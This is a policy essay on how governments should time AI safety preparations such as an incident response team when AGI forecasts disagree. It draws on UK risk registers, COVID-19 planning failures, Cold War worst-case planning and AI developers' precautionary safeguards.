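# Which AI capability forecast safety preparations should assume when developers and critics disagree

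## The disagreement and the choice it forces

Suppose that in December 2026 a government must decide whether to fund a team to respond to serious AI incidents, such as a model that breaks into hospital networks with nobody directing it, or one that gives a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen. Suppose also that it would take two years to recruit specialists, clear them for secret material, agree on access with AI developers and run exercises, and that the team would cost money every year afterwards. If ministers approved the team immediately, it would be ready in December 2028. Whether that is too late, about right or twenty years early depends on how quickly AI improves, and people who have studied the question for years disagree widely enough to support any of the three.

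Safety preparations are measures that a government or an AI developer takes in advance to prevent or limit harm from AI. They include response teams, safeguards inside models, security around them, testing laboratories, legal powers and emergency plans. Each preparation has a lead time, which is the time between deciding on it and having it ready. A planner needs a capability forecast to time that decision. The forecast states what AI will be able to do by when, and is best given as a probability distribution over dates. The most likely forecast is the outcome that a forecaster thinks most probable. The worst credible forecast is the most dangerous capability, or the earliest arrival, that a planner cannot dismiss on the evidence.

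AI researchers and defence planners mean different things by "capabilities". An AI capability is something an AI system can do, like finding flaws in software or breaking into the hospital. Defence planners usually mean what their own side can do. The clearer name for that is response capability, which is what a government or developer can do to prevent or contain harm, such as using the team.

Newspapers tend to quote a forecast as a single year, but that year can mean different things. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as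 likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the probability rises steeply and then declines over decades. Two ministers could therefore be given different years, 2028 and 2030, from the same forecast.

AI 2027 itself caused this kind of confusion. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. On Ord's account, 2027 had become an illustrative early case by the time they were writing the scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

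### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The heads of the AI companies expect it very soon, but they disagree about how soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027 (quoted by Ord in the Forethought essay). Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, used to say AGI was at least five to ten years away. He shortened that to three to five years early in 2026 and to two to three in October, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI may already have arrived. At the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said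 it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted by Siegler, 2026, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Brockman and Hassabis can both try the same public models, so part of their disagreement probably comes from the different standards they set for AGI. Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also proposed an "Einstein test", described by 程, which would give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could work out unprompted what Einstein published in 1905.

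Researchers who answer surveys give much later dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, taken from what they call the most recent large survey. The survey's results came out in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers gave their answers in 2023. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060. Since the median moved thirteen years in one year, the 2023 figure is a weak guide three years later. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist by 2027, which people who quote the median seldom mention.

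A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same experts repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 most of them expected AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050. That is later than 2047, but the question was different. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answer is partly a forecast of how fast experts change their minds. A dangerous system could exist for some time before most of the panel agreed.

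*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own answer. This matters more to a planner than any one date, because a minister who knew which expert to trust would still face about half of the spread.

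The AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo and Lifland, revises its forecasts every few months and has moved them in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the summer, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the speed in AI 2027.

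The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) clarifies that the group's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. A planner who expects some slowdown should therefore read these medians as somewhat early.

Some critics expect powerful AI later than the developers do, and others expect it sooner. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of this at around 6%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In the summer of 2026 Kokotajlo, an outsider, had a median forecast of less than two and a half years for AI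 at the level of top experts. Hassabis, the chairman of a leading developer, was then still saying three to five years for AGI, though he later shortened his forecast.

| Forecaster and date | What should arrive | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | The "AGI era" | Arguably now | Siegler |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |
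| Kokotajlo, summer 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median less than 2.5 years away | AI Futures Project |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, fairly low bar | Median about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong, and that doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 | Forethought |
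| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | Agreement among most of the panel that AGI exists | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### Four disputes under one name

The third column of that table lists dates for eight different events. People who argue about "timelines" may be disagreeing about what AI can do, when it will do more, how fast it will spread, or how much harm will follow, and the same person can be optimistic about one of these and sceptical about another.

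Forecasters disagree even about what AI can do today. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists rejected Brockman's description of the present. Test scores do not settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that forecasters can expect the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and still hold very different timelines, because some of them think the tests measure progress towards human-level AI poorly. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. A more useful question for the response team is whether a model can break into a defended network or help a novice with a pathogen. Sarma and colleagues note that such dangerous capabilities may come before AGI on any definition. If they do, every AGI date in the table is later than the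 date when the team would first have work to do.

People disagree about when AGI will arrive mostly because they disagree about whether today's methods are enough to build it. One camp expects AGI to come from more computing power and data, with modest improvements to existing designs. Amodei also expects a feedback loop, as AI that is good at coding and research helps build the next generation of AI. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach human level because they lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, so researchers must find another design first. A person's view on this can change their forecast by decades.

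In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because firms have to reorganise around it and regulators have to approve it. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory. They also observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A ministry planning to retrain workers should use the economist's forecast. The response team can rely less on slow diffusion, since a single model in the wrong hands is enough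 to require a response.

Even if a capability arrives as forecast, it may not cause much harm. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who patch them as well as the people who exploit them, and skill in the laboratory may not be enough to overcome real obstacles, such as getting hold of materials. Someone could accept Hassabis's date and still expect little damage. Forecasts of AI's importance do not help much in estimating harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among experts who answered both the first and eighth rounds of the panel, the share who thought AI would most probably rank as a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, but that ranking measures importance, and electricity would qualify for it too.

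Separating the questions removes some of the disagreement. Ord points out that "the world could change in a few years" and "it will more likely take ten to twenty" can both be true on one probability distribution, as they are on his own. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share definitions.

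### Why the midpoint is a poor plan

Ministers with two sets of advisers will feel some pull towards a date in the middle, which would save some money compared with starting now but give no protection if the earlier forecast is right. Hassabis's date is 2029 and the 2023 survey's median is 2047, so the midpoint is 2038. With a lead time of two years, the government would start building its team in 2036. The team would be ready nine years late if Hassabis is right and nine years early if the survey median is right. In the second case, the government would pay for the team throughout those nine years while its members trained on systems that would be long out of date by 2047.

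Planners should combine the advisers' probabilities rather than average their dates. Suppose the ministers give each view half the weight, and each adviser is fairly confident. The combined distribution then has two peaks, around 2029 and 2047, and the average date, around 2038, falls between them at a time neither adviser thinks likely. Real forecasts are broader and overlap more, as Ord shows for the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable view to hold. A mixture still shows the probability of an early arrival, which an average date hides. Ord's own median is also 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance to the next five years. He warns that compressing such a forecast into one number "would be very bad for your own planning".

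Splitting the budget can go wrong in the same way. Half a response team, with the specialists but without the clearances or access agreements, may be no use in an emergency. A compromise does less damage to preparations that can be divided, such as model testing, where half the money buys roughly half the tests. The response team also has a deadline, because Hassabis's window runs from October 2028 to October 2029. A team approved this month would be ready two months after the window opens, and one approved after October 2027 would miss it altogether.

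That leaves three answers that planners have seriously defended. They can plan on the most likely forecast and revise the plan as the forecast changes. They can plan on the worst credible forecast, on the view that being caught without a team is far worse than building one too soon. Or they can decline to pick a forecast and look for preparations that work acceptably across a range of futures. Ministers who plan on the worst credible forecast would approve the team now, while those who plan on the most likely one might approve it now or wait twenty years, depending on whose forecast they accept.

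## The case for planning on the most likely forecast

The main reason for planning on the most likely forecast is that money and skilled people are scarce. The specialists who would join an AI response team probably have jobs already, some of them protecting hospitals from ordinary criminals, and those hospitals would be less secure without them. The astronomer Lord Rees argued in a House of Lords debate in January 2023 that the government needed "a more rigorous assessment of what scenarios are most probable" to make the best use of limited resources (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

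Preparations are also more likely to be useful if they are designed for the most likely future. Suppose ministers can afford either the response team or a retraining programme for office workers, but not both. They think there is a 60% chance that AI's main harm over the next decade will be lost jobs, and a 40% chance that it will be serious incidents. If both harms would do equal damage, and each programme would halve the damage it targets, retraining is the better choice because it is more likely to be needed. The argument weakens as the damage from the less likely future grows.

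A plan that rests on a forecast with a date is also easier to check. If officials forecast in writing that models will be able to break into defended networks by 2030, they can test models every year, and Parliament can ask why the plan has not changed when the results are ahead of or behind the forecast. It is harder to hold officials to account for a worst-case plan, because a quiet year does not rule out a catastrophe in the next one. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can use the danger of under-preparing to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending. During the Cold War, for example, American fears of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles helped drive an arms build-up around 1960.

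### How the UK ranks its risks

Governments apply a related idea in risk registers, which rank threats by likelihood and potential harm. The UK keeps its full National Security Risk Assessment secret but publishes a version of it, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). In the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, an early account of the method, officials said they gave the greatest weight to the risks that were more likely and would have the greatest impact.

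Officials now score each sudden emergency from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, as the UK government (2026) explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. Impact scores run from minor to catastrophic. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood (a 5 to 25% chance) and 5 for impact. The government also counts a national power failure among the most significant risks, even though it thinks one is unlikely, because the effects would be catastrophic.

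The UK uses likelihood to compare threats with each other, then prepares for a bad case of each rather than the most likely one. For each threat, officials write and score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. These scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with some essential services out for several weeks.

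Critics say that the method shuts out the AI risks that matter most. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that the UK's assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. Both limits appear in the government's 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. A risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years and, in general, at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack could qualify without any probability, if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means and that the UK was vulnerable. (Elsewhere in the same document, officials wrote 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small and does not inspire much confidence in their handling of such low probabilities.)

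The Cabinet Office has since extended the two-year limit to five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and diseases, but kept it for malicious ones. It is unclear whether the floor of 1 in 100,000 still applies. Baroness Hallett (2024) explains in her *Module 1 report* for the Covid-19 inquiry that until 2019 the government ran one assessment over five years and another over twenty. Rees told the Lords that two years was too short for threats that may grow every year, like engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps twenty years ahead.

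The horizon matters more than the floor for a response team that takes two years to build. A novice making a pathogen with an AI's help is a malicious risk, so officials would add it to the register once they thought it could happen within two years. A team approved that day would be ready just as those two years ended. A model that breaks into hospital networks with nobody directing it would presumably count as an accident, which would give officials up to five years' notice, enough time to build the team.

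The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow challenge like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Departments must show how AI makes those emergencies worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Mengesha and colleagues object that this approach leaves out sudden AI crises that are hard to anticipate. A department could cover the pathogen case under biological attack, but it is less obvious who would write the entry for a model acting with nobody in charge.

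### What over-preparing for AI costs

If ministers prepare for an earlier or more dangerous forecast than the most likely one, and the most likely one proves right, they will have wasted resources. In their case against giving short timelines too much weight, Sarma and colleagues argue that money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems or useful applications of AI. They also argue that premature or badly designed rules impose compliance costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than startups, and that barriers to releasing models openly could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories.

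Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. A hospital's security staff might want a model to look for security flaws in their network before criminals find them, but a model trained to refuse all such requests will refuse theirs too. Sarma and colleagues add that fear of regulation may stop some research from starting, and nobody can count the inventions lost that way.

They put no figures on these costs. They argue that people underrate diffuse, delayed costs compared with vivid harms. That is plausible, but a minister can't judge from it whether the burden on startups is large or small. Anyone who demands numbers from people worried about catastrophe should want them here too.

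The costs also depend heavily on the type of preparation. Most of the costs listed come from regulating developers or restricting models, and a response team does neither. The team would take money and some scarce specialists, and it would need access agreements with the large developers, but it would not add to startups' legal costs. The case against over-preparing therefore applies much more strongly to an early licensing law than to a response team.

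For security and safety, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan on the shorter of the plausible timelines rather than the most likely one, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. They also warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

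Ranking threats by likelihood requires estimates of how likely each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, doubt that anyone has a usable estimate for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles it closely enough. Another is to work from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, using physics to judge what size would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements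 differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

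Checking forecasters' past records does not help much either, because someone could greatly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters throughout a career and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

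Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give restrictions on open models as an example. A reader replied under the essay that if the estimates are this poor, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The essay answers a similar worry, that forecasters might be underestimating the risk, by placing the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for limiting freedom, but it has little bearing on whether to spend public money on a team.

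None of this supports planning on the most likely forecast. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, officials cannot rate its likelihood as high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Even taken at face value, the tournament's results would not justify ignoring AI. The superforecasters' median, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is five times the UK's 2019 floor.

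The essay is more favorable to forecasts of what AI can do. It argues that people can usefully predict milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because these occur often enough to show who predicts them well. Forecasting when a model will first be able to break into a defended network is much more like forecasting a milestone than forecasting extinction. Ministers could accept the essay's whole argument and still use such a forecast to decide when to have the response team ready.

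### Influenza and COVID-19

Mengesha and colleagues cite the UK's pandemic planning as a failure of prediction. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, the government's assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. Hallett quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the annual chance of a pandemic at 3%, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and gave a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths.

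The 2019 assessment raised that figure to 820,000 deaths, with half the population falling ill. Its only other scenario for a new human disease would kill 200 people and make 2,000 ill. Officials had based this scenario on SARS, which a coronavirus caused in 2002 and 2003. COVID-19 was also caused by a coronavirus, but no scenario covered a coronavirus that spread on the scale of an influenza pandemic. Ministers virtually abandoned the country's only pandemic strategy, a 2011 plan for influenza, when COVID-19 arrived.

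The scenario with 200 deaths assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak, but nobody had considered pandemic-scale tracing for a new disease. The influenza scenario assumed mass illness, so officials planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to preventing the spread. Successive assessments stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

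Hallett blames both the reliance on a single scenario and the weight that officials placed on its likelihood. Two former chief scientific advisers, Mark Walport and Patrick Vallance, also told the inquiry that focusing on likelihood was an error. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised that likelihood should not be the main factor in setting priorities, because it is hard to assess with confidence across all risks.

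The details of the case suggest that the single scenario was more to blame. Officials were not wrong to put influenza first, since Hallett herself says that it was and remains the greatest risk of its kind. Nor had they planned for the most likely outcome, since 750,000 deaths was a deliberately severe case. The likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 did not rule out a coronavirus pandemic either. Hallett judged that one was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, and it would surely have cleared that threshold. Officials left it out because they treated SARS as the only model for a disease other than influenza, and assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic.

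The government would probably have included something like COVID-19 if it had written ten pandemic scenarios and ranked them by likelihood. Keeping only the deadliest scenario, however unlikely, would probably have led it to choose influenza again. Ranking by likelihood still did some harm, because influenza's place at the top of the list made it easy to believe that the pandemic problem was under control.

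The Cabinet Office explains that any new disease spread by breathing is likely to resemble influenza in some ways, so a plan for one should overlap with a plan for another. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity". This is the argument from scarce resources again, and here following it saved officials some time but did very great harm. But a better forecast would not have been enough by itself, because the failure to plan for stopping the spread would have led to deaths in an influenza pandemic too.

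The government has since replaced influenza with a more general pandemic scenario. It now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The register's matrix still includes likelihood.

### Why the likeliest forecast is often wrong

If the chance of a pandemic is 3% each year, the most likely forecast for any single year is no pandemic. A government that planned only on that forecast, one year at a time, would never prepare for one. If the risk stays the same, the chance is about 14% over five years and 46% over twenty, and it passes 50% only when planners look 23 years ahead. The most likely forecast therefore depends on the period planners choose, and they can easily overlook that choice because they make it before looking at the evidence.

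The chance that the most likely forecast is right also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, so he gave at most a 27% chance to 2028 itself, his most likely year, and was at least 73% confident that it was wrong. This is normal because, when there are many possible years, even the most likely one is usually wrong.

Adding details to a forecast makes it even less likely to be right. Suppose the response team's planners assume that the first serious incident will come before 2032, that it will be a cyberattack, and that the model will belong to an American company they can contact. If they give these assumptions chances of 60%, 60% and 70%, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about one in four. The plan as a whole is probably wrong, even though each assumption was the most likely one available.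 Mengesha and colleagues conclude that investments tailored to one scenario are a poor bet, since even the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted.

Revising the plan regularly does not fully solve this. Ord gives about a one in five chance that AI able to take over the world will arrive within five years, so the most likely outcome for that period is that it will not. Ministers who asked again every five years could correctly get the same answer each time until the period in which the AI arrived, when the team would still be two years from ready.

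A more careful minister would look further ahead than the team's lead time, plan for the most likely range of dates instead of a single year, and leave the type of incident open. That policy is much easier to defend. It also requires her to consider most of the probability distribution, including the early dates she thinks unlikely.

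## The case for planning on the worst credible forecast

Ministers who plan on the worst credible forecast build the response team in time for the early dates, even though they accept that those dates are probably wrong. If the team is ready in December 2028 and has nothing to do until 2040, the government will have wasted about eleven years of salaries. If a model shuts down a hospital network in 2029 and there is no team, the government won't be able to build one in time, however much it spends.

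Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) is the best-known statement of this view. McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it". He argued that to deter the Soviet Union, the United States needed enough nuclear weapons to absorb a surprise attack by the whole Soviet force and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. Planners therefore had to be pessimistic about both Soviet capabilities and Soviet intentions. He also warned them against preparing only for the most probable case.

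Long lead times were a large part of McNamara's reasoning. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a later television interview, he recalled that missiles ordered in November 1962 would take five to seven years to design, build and deploy. He therefore had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s when he barely knew the size of the current one. His estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce in that time covered a wide range, and he chose a high figure that he called the "most probable worst case". On that basis he ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type.

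Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, thought fewer would do, perhaps 400 as McNamara loosely remembered it. McNamara suspected Kaysen had planned on the most probable case. He conceded that Kaysen might have been right about the number, but said the most probable case was "not the basis on which the Secretary of Defense should be making recommendations".

Sarma and colleagues apply much the same rule to AI when they advise planning on the shorter timelines. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They reason that a model able to help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even before anyone sells it. Governments therefore need to test models before release, which requires skilled staff and access to developers' systems.

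They also admit that many preparations would come too late on the shortest credible timelines. The response team, for example, can't be ready before December 2028, and some company leaders expect human-level AI sooner. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and put quick measures first. Ministers could fund the team and, for the two years before it is ready, agree on emergency contacts with each large developer and borrow a few specialists who already have security clearances.

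### Deciding which forecasts are credible

Planners can't apply McNamara's rule until someone decides which cases are plausible. He used a physical limit, the number of missiles Soviet factories could build in seven years. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. A developer can't train a model without enough chips and electricity, and planners can measure the supply of both. Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and investment among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, and predictions of particular dates among the least robust.

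Computing power limits AI capability less strictly than factory capacity limits missile production, though. Nobody knows how capable a model can become with a given amount of computing, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less.

A planner can also extend recent trends. Suppose the length of hacking task a model can complete has been doubling every eight months. In the two years it takes to build the response team, that length would grow eightfold, or 64-fold if it doubled every four months instead. A worst-case planner would use the faster rate if models had already kept it up for a while, but would need another reason to assume a rate nobody has seen. Trends can also speed up or slow down. Sarma and colleagues give only a medium rating to the pattern by which models improve predictably with more computing and data, because a change in design or training could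 end it.

Tests of existing models set a minimum for the forecast. If a model has broken into a practice network, a planner can't dismiss the possibility of an attack on a real one. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the best instructions or given the model the right tools. A reasonable planner might therefore assume that models can do somewhat more than anyone has yet seen them do.

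The clearest way to limit which forecasts count as credible is to set a minimum probability and ignore anything less likely. With a minimum of 10%, the worst credible date is the earliest one by which a forecaster gives the AI a 10% chance of arriving. This removes much of the disagreement about dates. The medians of Kokotajlo, Ord and the surveyed researchers were up to 17 years apart, but their 10% dates were about 2027, 2029 and 2027. The close match is partly luck, because these forecasts concern different kinds of AI and the survey is three years old. Still, ministers who plan on the 10% dates have much less need to know which adviser is right.

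The choice of floor can also determine whether a forecast counts as credible. The Redwood researcher gave around a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. That researcher would have to treat the forecast as credible with a floor of 5%, but could ignore it with a floor of 10%. The UK's 2019 floor of 1 in 100,000 would exclude almost no serious prediction about AI.

### What happens without a limit

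Worst-case planning has no obvious stopping point unless planners set a limit. In December 1962, McNamara told President Kennedy that he would work out how many nuclear weapons the country required, then "take that requirement and double it and buy it". The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The head of the Air Force cut that to 3,000, and McNamara cut it to 1,000, though all of them were planning against the same adversary, the Soviet Union. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, McNamara recalled that planners who wanted to be absolutely sure of deterrence had arbitrarily picked a very high figure for nuclear weapons based in Europe.

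Pessimism also accumulates when planners apply it at every step. McNamara's staff assumed a well-coordinated surprise attack and took pessimistic values for the accuracy and reliability of Soviet weapons. He later admitted that they had also exaggerated how much damage Soviet leaders would accept. If a planner makes three independent assumptions, and each has a 10% chance of the outcome being that bad or worse, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. A minister could easily approve such a plan believing it prepared for a one-in-ten case. She can avoid this by applying the probability floor to the whole scenario instead of to each assumption.

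An exaggerated threat can discourage preparation. Alain Enthoven, an economist on McNamara's staff, compared the ground forces of NATO and the Soviet alliance by counting soldiers, tanks and guns, and found them roughly equal. Military officers counted divisions, which made the Soviet side look far larger. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven complained that people who believed the larger figures thought the position was hopeless, so they did not strengthen NATO's conventional forces. He also suspected that Americans' sense of weakness had encouraged Khrushchev to be more belligerent in 1961. Ministers who believe an extreme AI forecast could likewise decide that no response team would help.

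### Precautionary safeguards at AI companies

AI developers already plan on the worst credible case for some of their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had designed for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic knew that the model's relevant knowledge had improved. It had not established that the model could give that much help, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters to block dangerous help with such weapons and tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional. It also set an upper limit by ruling out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

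OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company's rules require extra safeguards for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but treated it as if it could. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its use for signs of weapons work. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same approach to hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's cybersecurity threshold.

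Both companies planned for the more dangerous possibility, but within limits. They assumed that a model might have crossed the next threshold, which is much narrower than assuming it might be able to do anything. They also limited the burden of the safeguards by aiming them at particular dangers, and they still released the models, which a company planning for the very worst case might have withheld. Each company also made the final judgement about its own product, and a firm that wants to release a model on time has a motive to decide that its tests have ruled out the worst.

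Ministers have a harder decision than the companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI were judging models that already existed, and they had safeguards ready only because they had started developing them earlier, when the need was less certain. If ministers waited until tests could no longer rule out an attack on a hospital network, they would still be two years away from having a team.

### The bomber and missile gaps

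The Cold War provides a longer record of worst-case forecasts, and the early ones were badly wrong. In the mid-1950s American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "bomber gap". In 1965 the Soviet Union had just over 200 heavy bombers, including tankers, while the United States had 630, excluding tankers, according to McNamara's draft memorandum *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965).

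The fear then moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A 1958 estimate projected 500 Soviet ICBMs by about 1962. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

| Soviet weapons | American forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | Up to 800 by about 1960 | Just over 200 in 1965 |
| ICBMs, forecast in 1958 | 500 by about 1962 | 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961, and 224 in mid-1965 |
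| ICBMs, forecast in 1965 | 500 to 800 launchers by mid-1970 | More than 1,200 by the end of 1970 |

McNamara told WGBH that the Air Force and the CIA had made separate estimates, and that someone had leaked the Air Force's more alarming one to Congress. The "missile gap" became a major issue in the 1960 election. As the new defence secretary, McNamara spent three or four weeks checking it and found a large gap in America's favour. He recalled that the United States had about 6,000 nuclear warheads, including those on bombers, to use against the Soviet Union, which had about 300 to use against the United States. He thought the Air Force had misread thin evidence in good faith.

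McNamara ordered the 1,000 Minutemen after learning this. He no longer believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, but he still thought it could catch up in the time it took to build American missiles. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, he said "we were wrong". The Soviet Union built fewer missiles than it could have, and the United States ended up with more than it needed for deterrence. By 1967 the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, although McNamara said in his speech that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

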